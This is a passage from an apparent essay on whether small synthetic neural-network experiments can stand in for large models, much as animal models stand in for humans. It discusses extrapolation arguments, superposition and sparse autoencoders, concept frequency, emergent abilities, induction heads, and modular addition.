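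The averages hid large differences between mouse models. Models in which mice were infected by injecting staphylococcus bacteria or puncturing the gut matched most human studies at about 62 percent, which is as well as human studies matched each other. Two other models, one using a bacterial toxin and the other a lung infection, showed no correlation with human disease. Weidner and colleagues chose the best models from only nine mouse studies, after seeing the results, so the 62 percent is probably somewhat too high. Even so, it makes more sense to ask which mouse model suits which disease than to ask whether mice resemble people.

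Someone comparing a small network with a large one has to choose which cases to compare, as Seok, Takao and their colleagues did. A researcher might look only at the combinations that both networks learn late, find that rarity lengthens the delay in both, and conclude that the small network is a good model. That comparison leaves out every combination that the large network gets wrong for some other reason. Starting from a full list of the large network's failures would show how many of them the small network can explain.

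Another useful check is to compare small experiments with one another. Researchers used all three mouse models to study inflammation, but the models agreed poorly with one another, with an R² of at most 0.13. If two artificial tasks meant to represent the same failure agree this poorly, at least one of them is a poor guide to the large model, and researchers can learn this without training a large model.

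### Models that suggest and models that test

In 1993, the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks divided animal models into two types, a distinction that *Evaluating animal models* describes as influential. Researchers use a hypothetical analogue model to generate ideas about humans, which they must then test on humans. A causal analogue model is supposed to serve as a test of such ideas.

Researchers who treat an animal as a causal analogue of a human reason that the two share some properties, the animal has a further property, and so the human probably has it too. LaFollette and Shanks accept this inference only if the shared properties are causal, they are causally connected to the further property, and the species do not differ in any causally relevant way.

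LaFollette and Shanks argue that the last condition usually fails. Evolution explains why related animals can do the same things, such as clearing a poison from the blood, but they can do them by different mechanisms. Humans process about 80 percent of phenol by one reaction and 12 percent by another. In rats the shares are 45 and 40 percent, and pigs rely almost entirely on the second reaction. All three get rid of phenol, so a researcher who looked only at the outcome would miss the difference. They conclude that animals are a good source of hypotheses about human mechanisms but a poor way to test them.

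The third condition is too strict, since any two species will differ in some way that affects the result a little. If a drug works by the same route in rats and humans but twice as strongly in rats, rats are still a good guide to whether it works in humans. According to *Models and mechanisms*, a basic challenge for any account of animal research is to explain how an inference can be sound despite relevant differences. *Evaluating animal models* also finds the two-way division flawed and proposes one based on how researchers actually use their models.

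The division is useful for a small synthetic experiment, though. The disclaimer by Okawa and colleagues puts their coloured shapes in the first group, but their advice to train for longer depends on the shapes belonging in the second. A practitioner who follows that advice without a further test is relying on the small network as a causal analogue.

A source of hypotheses must also meet some standards. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, set standards for a case where the language model is the "animal" and children are the target. They study how children learn that "gave a treat to Luna" can become "gave Luna a treat", while "donated the book to the library" cannot change in the same way. They train their models on speech addressed to children and require them to know basic English grammar, distinguish verbs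 that allow the change from verbs that do not, recognize an invented word as a verb, and reproduce results that psychologists have already obtained with children. They simulate experiments that nobody has done only after the models meet these requirements, and they present the results as hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

A study of coloured shapes could follow the same order. Researchers would first list the known failures of large image models, then check which of them the small network reproduces, and draw new hypotheses only from a network that passes this check. Developers would then have a reason to test these hypotheses before others, though the check would not show that they are true.

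### The extrapolator's circle

The strongest philosophical objection to causal analogues does not depend on any particular difference between species. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle, and Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes his account of it at length. The argument has four steps:

1. A model is worth using only if researchers cannot learn enough by studying the target directly.
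2. They may carry a result over only if the model and the target are alike in the respects that cause the result.
3. To establish this, they must know how the target produces the result.
4. But if they know that, they no longer need the model.

Steel rejects the third step. In his view, researchers do not need to know the whole causal process in the target, because it can be enough to compare the target with the model at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. He calls this comparative process tracing. Late stages are especially informative, since a difference earlier in the process will often show up there.

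His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it have more cancer, but that alone does not prove it is the cause, and a trial that fed it to people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver, the remaining poison attached to DNA, and the affected cells had an unusual number of mutations of one kind. Human cells in a dish developed the same kind of mutation. The rat was therefore the better model for humans.

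Human cells accumulated more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that aflatoxin may affect humans more strongly. But Trott points out that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, so the setting could explain the difference. More generally, researchers must already know where the species are likely to differ in order to choose the right stages. Decades of work on metabolism provide that knowledge for poisons. Steel's method greatly reduces the circularity where such knowledge exists, but it helps less with a system that nobody understands well.

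*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists four strategies for extrapolation: comparative process tracing, counting earlier successes, relying on shared ancestry, and looking for a result that holds across several different models. According to the paper, a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. On this view, Allen-Zhu's success with Canon layers only weakly supports an unrelated finding about coloured shapes, as does the mere fact that the small and large models are both diffusion models.

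Researchers could apply process tracing to the red strawberry with little effort. In the explanation that Park and colleagues imitated with shapes, incomplete captions lead the model to treat red as part of what "strawberry" means, and the model then produces red fruit. A researcher with access to the large model could check the middle step directly by testing whether the model's internal representation of "strawberry" is closer to that of "red strawberry" than its representation of "car" is to that of "red car". If it is not, that would count against the explanation from the small network, whatever the pictures look like.

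### Shared ancestry and shared design

Mice and humans resemble each other because they have common ancestors. Almost 99 percent of mouse genes have a human equivalent, as Weidner and colleagues note, so it is reasonable to expect many shared mechanisms. Small and large networks resemble each other because they share a design. Both may use the same layers, the same rule for updating the parameters, and even the same code, which is a closer match than between any two species. The design determines how a network learns, but what it learns also depends on the data. If one network is trained on triangles and an identical one on web photographs, they may end up with very different mechanisms.

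Small and large models may not share a design either. The coloured-shapes network removed noise with a U-Net, as Stable Diffusion does, but Qwen-Image-2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 use transformers. As developers change their designs, an old small experiment can become a worse model of current systems.

The comparison also depends on what the small network is supposed to represent. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* distinguishes a model that serves as an example of a larger group from one that stands in for a specific target. Zebrafish and rodents are both examples of vertebrates, but rodents also stand in for humans. A small diffusion model is an example of a diffusion model, so whatever it does is something diffusion models can do. Using it as a stand-in for Stable Diffusion requires separate evidence that the relevant causes are similar in both.

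Biologists also use "model organism" in a narrower sense. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli reserve the term for species such as the mouse and the fruit fly. Large communities have standardized these species and studied them as whole organisms, so that results from many laboratories can be combined and compared with results from other species. Ankeny and Leonelli call other species used in research "experimental organisms". By this standard, a dataset of coloured shapes made for a few papers is closer to an experimental organism. It could become more like a model organism if many groups used the same tasks and networks and pooled their results.

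In one respect, AI researchers are much better placed than medical researchers. They can copy a large network, change one part of the copy and see what happens. They can also train networks of intermediate size, whereas there is no series of animals leading from mouse to human. Toneva (2026), who studies language models as models of the brain, gives an example of what such access makes possible in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Her group found that models trained only on text could predict activity in a part of the brain that processes the sounds of speech. The group suspected that the models were tracking the number of letters in each word, which correlates with the number of sounds. When the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict that brain activity.

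The model did match the brain, but the mechanism was different. Toneva adds that her group caught the problem only because scientists already understand this part of the brain fairly well, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Researchers can intervene freely in her model but not in the brain, whereas they can intervene in both a small and a large network, at least if they work for the developer or the developer has released the parameters. This weakens the first step of the circle, since the obstacle to studying the target directly is often cost. A small network is therefore easier to check against its target than a mouse is, and researchers have less excuse for skipping the check.

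The comparison is weakest when it comes to data. Toneva likens large AI models to organisms because researchers did not build them to test a theory and have to discover how they work. The internal mechanism of a network trained on coloured shapes may also surprise the experimenter, but the experimenter invented its training data, often with a particular theory in mind. A mouse, by contrast, breathes the same air as a person and can catch some of the same infections. The nearest thing to artificial data in animal research is an artificial disease, such as the one researchers cause by injecting endotoxin into a healthy mouse. Even then, they choose only the trigger, and the mouse's body produces the illness.

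The designer of a synthetic dataset knows everything in it, and can therefore tell exactly which change in the data caused which change in the network. But the experiment cannot reveal failures whose causes the designer left out. Animal models in medicine have a milder form of this limitation. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked well in animals and in patients, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus responsible for it does not occur in rodents. Similarly, an experiment on coloured shapes with perfect labels cannot reveal a failure caused by misleading captions.

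## What can a small study give to later work on large models?

A small study can help people who study large models even if it settles nothing about those models. Okawa and colleagues promised frameworks, control variables and hypotheses, meaning ideas about what to look for, what to change and what to expect. Other small studies have offered the same things, and some of their ideas have a longer record in larger systems.

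### A framework: more features than dimensions

Perhaps the best-known framework from small synthetic experiments concerns neurons, the single units inside a network. Researchers would like each neuron to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in a picture. Some do, but many, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

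They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, and they assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. In a layer with two neurons, this space has two dimensions, so only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. A layer that uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. It would explain the puzzling neurons, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each one.

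Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each example in their data is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column gives the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

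The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has weight 1, the second has weight −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h is 1 and the two outputs before ReLU are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output matches the input exactly. The same works for the second feature alone. But if both features have value 1, they cancel out, h is 0 and the network recovers neither. The arrangement therefore helps only if the features rarely occur together. Without ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error, and a purely linear network never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

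Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented four features in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon needs sparse features because active features interfere with each other's outputs. If all five directions have length 1, a fully active feature adds about 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and subtracts about 0.81 from the other two. ReLU removes the negative amounts, and a small negative constant in b can remove the positive ones. This works less well when two or more features are active at once, which happens 26 percent of the time at 80 percent sparsity but only 8 percent of the time at 90 percent.

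The experiment shows that superposition can happen in at least one system, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition itself to carry over but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. In support, they list observations of real networks that fit the theory. In one image classifier, for instance, neurons that respond to unrelated things are more common in the later layers, which detect rarer and therefore sparser features. These observations were already known, so they support the theory less than a successful new prediction would.

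### From the toy network to Claude

If a layer stores its features in superposition, researchers cannot find them by inspecting neurons one at a time and have to recover the hidden directions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that recovering these directions is a standard mathematical problem called sparse coding, but warned that the problem would be massive for a large language model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, attempted it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is roughly the toy network turned inside out. The toy network squeezes a long list with few active entries into a short one. A sparse autoencoder takes a short list, the activity x of one layer, and expands it into a long list with few active entries. The strength of feature i is

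fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity as x̂, a constant plus the sum of all the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

Eight months earlier, the Anthropic team had shown that the method could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, and the main worry was that it would not work at commercial scale. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the activity of Claude's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in that activity. But many features were dead, meaning they never became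 active in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead features made up 2 percent of the smallest autoencoder and 65 percent of the largest, so a 32-fold increase in features produced only about 11 times as many live ones.

Some of the live features seem meaningful. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also set features to chosen values and observed the effect on the model's answers. One test raised the activation of a feature that normally responds to code for adding numbers, while the model was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is stronger evidence for the interpretation of the feature than a match with text, because the interpretation was based only on contexts where the feature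 was already active.

The toy study clearly demonstrated superposition, which gave people a reason to look for many more features than a layer has dimensions and some hope of finding them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits it with triggering the efforts to decode superposition in this way. Others had already suggested superposition, though, and researchers had invented the mathematical method long before. Some had even applied a version of it to transformers in 2021, but they looked for no more features than the layer had dimensions.

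### Does a fruitful framework have to be true?

Later work has raised doubts about what sparse autoencoders find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values. An autoencoder that has found a network's real features should do much better than one with random features. The two scored almost the same:

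| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through its features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The autoencoder may still have learned them, but sensible-looking features and successful edits are now weaker evidence of this than they seemed in 2024.

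*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collects further negative results. When researchers retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, only about 30 percent of the features recurred. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, detected concepts better than classifiers that used autoencoder features. Prompting steered a model better than autoencoder features did, and so did a direction obtained by subtracting one average activity from another.

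The result on steering and a comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity* may both be correct, though they seem to conflict. In that comparison, autoencoder features often worked and directions found by subtraction mostly failed. But Templeton and colleagues computed those directions from only a handful of examples, and they warned that the comparison might not apply when more are available.

None of this refutes superposition, because a network could store features in superposition even if the autoencoder fails to recover them. The autoencoder could also be useful for steering even if the network stores something else. A false theory can lead to useful work, as when Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines in 1824 while treating heat as a fluid. So the amount of research that superposition has inspired is not evidence that large models use it. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* seems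 to agree. It calls features and superposition a "pragmatically useful theory" that "still isn't that tested", and considers it plausible that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

The toy network can also help test decoding methods, even if the theory is not true of large models. The experimenter knows the real features in artificial data and can check directly whether a method recovers them. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Elhage and colleagues began a line of work that serves as a controlled test bed for such methods. A method that fails even on data made to suit it is unlikely to succeed on Claude, and one that passes might still fail there if Claude's features do not resemble the invented ones.

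Researchers are also still developing the theory of superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought the most important practical question was how to control whether superposition occurs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero, was a good way to change the amount of superposition in toy networks with 1,000 features. Developers can also set weight decay in large models, so they could test this result there.

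### A control variable: the diversity of training tasks

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the network's weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies it using linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs x and outputs y that follow a hidden linear rule, y = w · x plus some noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Each choice of w counts as a separate task, and the researchers varied the number of different tasks in training.

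A network could solve these prompts in two ways. It could work out which of the training tasks fit the examples and average them according to how well they fit:

ŵ = Σ pₖwₖ, with pₖ proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − wₖ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or the network could estimate w afresh from the examples, allowing for every w that the data-generating process might produce. If these follow a standard bell curve, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, a textbook method:

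ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y contain all the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and I is the identity matrix.

The two methods differ most on a new task. Suppose w is a single slope and the only slopes in training were 1 and 3. Given many examples with slope 2.5, the first method converges to 3 because that is the closest slope it has stored, while the second converges to 2.5.

The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes the finding as a phase transition. With few training tasks, the network behaves as if only those tasks exist. Above a certain diversity of tasks, it comes close to the general solution and can solve tasks it was not trained on.

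More varied training data also helps in richer settings. The same essay reports that language models handled a grammatical construction they had never seen better when related constructions in their training data contained more varied words. In another experiment, an agent's ability to reason about new causal structures depended on how varied its training structures were. However, the essay mentions a sharp transition only for the regression task.

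To look for the transition in a large language model, researchers have to decide what counts as one task in web text. In the regression experiment, a task is one value of w. A web page might contain a translation, an argument and a recipe, and researchers could divide these into tasks in many ways. Until they agree on a measure of task diversity, they can say that diversity matters but not whether a given model is above the threshold.

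### Frequency: a threshold or a slope?

The frequency of a concept is easier to measure, because researchers can search captions for it. Okawa and colleagues, using coloured shapes, found that a network learned to change an object's shape only when the number of examples reached a threshold. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts appear in large web datasets of captioned images, and compared these counts with how well models trained on such data handle each concept.

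Frequency mattered there too, but performance improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points require a total of 10,000 examples. On such a curve, each extra example helps less than the one before, and the ability never appears suddenly.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because an average over concepts can hide a sharp threshold for each one. Suppose a model learns four concepts abruptly, after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. With 10 examples of each, it knows one concept, so its average accuracy is 25 percent. The average rises to 50 percent with 100 examples of each, 75 percent with 1,000 and 100 percent with 10,000. This is a straight line when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, even though the model learned each concept abruptly.

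It is hard to tell from the web data whether this happens, because common concepts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as clearer photographs or less ambiguous names. A better test would vary the frequency of one concept in the training set of a medium-sized model and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Repeating this for several concepts would show whether each has a threshold and how widely the thresholds differ. The small experiment already suggests that they differ, since the network started changing colours without a comparable wait.

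Okawa and colleagues propose that developers could leave a few harmful images in the training data. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the model's ability to produce such images changes with their number. The proposal is reasonable if the model learns nothing below a threshold. But if ability rises with the logarithm of the number of images, removing 90 percent of them reduces it only as much as a tenfold increase would have raised it. A developer who had confirmed that frequency matters in the large model, without checking how, could still make the wrong decision.

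### A hypothesis: composition makes abilities appear suddenly

Okawa and colleagues suggest that abilities appear suddenly partly because many tasks combine several simpler abilities, so progress on each one multiplies. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many sudden jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is about p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent. Giving credit for each correct token makes the jump disappear.

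Both accounts use the same mathematics, but Okawa and colleagues multiply probabilities of success across abilities, while Schaeffer and colleagues multiply them across tokens. Each group could accept the other's curves. They disagree about which curve is misleading, and the answer depends partly on what the curve is used for. Someone who asks for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one, so the strict score matters to them. For forecasting when a model will acquire the ability, the gradual score is more useful because it changes earlier.

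But the two explanations also make different predictions. If Okawa and colleagues are right, the delay should depend on how many abilities a task requires, whereas if the choice of metric is the whole explanation, it should depend on how strictly researchers score the answer. To test this, researchers could write questions with one-word answers that require one, two or four facts, and record the probability that models of increasing size assign to the correct word instead of marking answers right or wrong. If the probability for four-fact questions stays near zero for longer and then rises steeply, all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause. Researchers could also keep the number of facts at one and ask for longer answers. A jump that appears only when they score the long answers strictly would support Schaeffer and colleagues.

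A further test would measure each ability separately, multiply the results and compare the product with performance on the combined task. If the model does worse than the product, it still has to learn to combine the abilities, and neither account is complete. The small blue triangle appeared late, which suggests that this can happen.

A smooth curve does not prove that learning is gradual. In some of their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues watched individual features jump from one arrangement to another during training. The total error fell suddenly with each jump, sometimes by very little. They suspect that the smooth learning curves of larger models consist of many such jumps. If so, replacing a strict score with a gradual average may hide real jumps as well as remove false ones.

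### From artificial grammar to web text

*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) takes a prediction from artificial data and checks it on natural text and images. A program generates the artificial data from a grammar. It starts with one hidden symbol, replaces it with a string of s symbols, and then replaces each of those in the same way, until it has gone through L levels. With s = 2 and L = 3, this gives a sequence of eight visible tokens. Each hidden symbol has m possible replacements, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol.

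They trained diffusion models on these sequences. The noise replaces some tokens at random, and the network learns to undo the replacements. After training, they generated 1,024 sequences and checked how many obeyed the rules at each level. The network first learned the lowest-level rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, and needed more data for each higher level.

Favero and colleagues explain this order by the way a network could discover synonyms. Two strings that stand for the same hidden symbol appear in the same contexts, so a network can group them by their correlations with other tokens. Once it has grouped them, it can treat each group as a single symbol and look for patterns one level up. At level ℓ, with v symbols in the vocabulary, the correlations have a typical size of

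1 / √(v³mℓ⁺²)

With P training examples, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about

1 / √(v²mP)

The network can detect the correlations once the fluctuations are no larger than the correlations themselves. Setting the two expressions equal gives

P ≈ vmℓ⁺¹

The power of m is ℓ + 2 in the first formula and ℓ + 1 in the last. Each further level multiplies the required data by m and the length of the coherent stretch by s. With eight synonyms (m = 8) and s = 2, doubling that length takes eight times as much data. In the experiments, the required data grew with m roughly in line with the formula.

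This differs greatly from the formula by Okawa and colleagues, in which extra abilities add little time because the network learns them side by side. In the grammar, the network cannot learn a level until it has learned the one below. The amount of training needed therefore depends on the kind of composition, and researchers would have to find out which kind a task involves before applying either formula to a large model.

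Favero and colleagues predicted that a diffusion model with limited training would produce text or images that are coherent only over short distances, and that these distances would grow with training. They tested this by training a transformer of about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After about 70 million training tokens, the words in its output were no more correlated than expected by chance. After a billion, it put words together sensibly over short stretches but did not form coherent sentences. The correlations extended over longer distances as training continued to about ten billion tokens.

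For images, they trained a model of about 120 million parameters on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared generated and real images using the layers of a separate recognition network. Its early layers respond to local details, and its later layers respond to more global content. The generated images came to resemble real ones first in the early layers and then in the deeper ones.

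The phenomenon therefore transferred to natural data, in networks that are still small by current standards. The test was not very demanding, because long word sequences are rarer than short ones, and almost any method that learns from examples will need more data to get them right. The result fits the grouping of synonyms, but it also fits other explanations. Favero and colleagues did not test the quantitative law on natural data, and they could not have just inserted the numbers, because nobody knows how many synonyms or levels to assign to English. A harder test would be to measure how quickly correlations fade with distance in real text, calculate from this how much data a model needs for each length, and compare the result with the model's output. Their claim that the order of learning reflects "a fundamental property of diffusion models" goes further than one grammar and two natural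 datasets can support.

### When an offer becomes a contribution

A researcher who designs both the task and the explanation can easily build the explanation into the task. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* calls this "setting your own homework" and gives the example of someone who believes the mind works by logic, writes a logic puzzle, and shows that a logical system solves it. The essay recommends separating creating a problem from proposing a solution, and keeping one fixed while changing the other.

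A framework contributes to the study of large models when it leads researchers to do work they probably wouldn't have done otherwise. Superposition has done this, while the concept graph has so far done less. Favero and colleagues cite the coloured-shapes study as earlier work, but they used a grammar because they wanted rules that build on one another, which the graph lacks. To count as true of large models as well as useful, a framework also needs to make a prediction that could turn out to be false for them. Elhage and colleagues offer such a prediction. In their toy networks, superposition made the output easier to disrupt with small, deliberate changes to the input. If this holds generally, large models that resist such changes should have less superposition.

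To study a control variable in a large model, researchers need to measure it there and change it experimentally while holding everything else fixed. They should report the shape of the effect as well as its direction. Concept frequency comes closer to meeting these conditions than task diversity does, because researchers can already measure it in web data.

Testing a hypothesis is more informative when a plausible rival predicts a different result. The prediction that coherence grows with training held on web text, but no plausible rival had predicted otherwise. The claim that composition makes abilities appear suddenly does have a rival, which is that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. The two explanations predict different results on the one-word questions.

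## Can a mechanism found in a small network be assumed in a large one?

When researchers take a small network apart, they can sometimes explain exactly how it produces a behaviour. It is then tempting to extend the explanation to a large network that behaves the same way:

1. The small network shows behaviour B, and it does so through mechanism M.
2. The large network also shows B.
3. Therefore, the large network also uses M.

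The conclusion does not follow, because networks may produce B in several ways, just as rats and pigs clear phenol from the blood by different reactions. The argument also needs the premise that networks of this kind produce B only through M. Analyzing one network cannot establish that premise, because it is a claim about all networks of this kind.

The universality hypothesis is a general version of this premise in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks. The hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

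The two stated premises can also be wrong. Researchers may have misidentified M in the small network, or they may have measured different behaviours under the same name in the two networks. All of these problems have come up in research on three mechanisms first studied in small networks: a rule for copying text, a way of adding numbers, and a form of learning within the prompt.

### A copying rule

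Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each attend to different tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, a name that consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the text has reached "urs", the model completes it in three steps:

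1. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's representation. The representation of the first "leys" therefore shows that it follows "urs".
2. A head in a later layer, working on the second "urs", searches for tokens that follow "urs" and attends to the first "leys".
3. The same head raises the probability that the next token is "leys".

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. It also causes mistakes. One model became worse at predicting the name in "Mrs Potter" after it formed induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

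Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads, as expected, because an induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

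The evidence was strongest in small models, where Olsson and colleagues could intervene. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could follow the rule, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement. When they removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They graded their evidence by type of model, where MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately:

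| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their full-scale series, which included models with up to 13 billion parameters, and had at most 15 saved stages of training for each model. Much of their case for large models therefore rests on measurements that look similar at every size. They reasonably ask where the mechanism could change between small and large models if no measurement shows a change, but they also suggest one answer. Larger models have more heads, and some of these might combine in other useful ways at the same point in training. They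 grade the step from small models to large ones as "Analogy".

The small models trained on ordinary web text and books, and random sequences served only to identify induction heads. Because the type of data stays roughly the same as size changes, extrapolating to large models should be easier than extrapolating from coloured shapes to photographs.

However, "induction head" means something slightly different in large models. In small models, the team traced the three steps through the parameters. They could not do this in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Finding such a head in a large model shows that the model can copy, but not that it follows the same steps.

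In GPT-2, an older language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position. A later head then attends to the token one position after that copy. Both methods complete "Dursleys" correctly, so at least two mechanisms can produce even this simple behaviour.

### Few-shot learning in larger models

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task from solved examples in the prompt. This is narrower than predicting late tokens well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads few-shot learning depends on in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

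They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the head's average output. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head was carrying information about the task.

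Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent for both roles, and in the others 5 to 15 percent of the top-ranked heads did. But function vector heads usually scored higher on the induction test than about 90 percent of all heads. This complicates removal experiments, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that partly serve as function vector heads.

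Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the other induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally, so an experiment on that model alone would have been a poor guide to the larger ones.

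The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for copying random tokens. They selected the heads on one set of tasks and tested most of the effects of removal on another, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement of late and early tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as model size increased. Olsson and colleagues' result therefore partly held up on this measure, but it did not extend to few-shot learning, although both abilities are called "in-context learning".

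Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop during training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when induction heads appeared, so their copying rule may be an early stage of the later mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vector heads still developed.

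Induction heads remain important for tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This control does not rule out the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found, since random heads are less likely to carry information about the task.

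### Addition on a circle

The best-known mechanism from a small synthetic experiment is a way of doing modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when it learned to answer nearly all of them. Researchers call this late success grokking.

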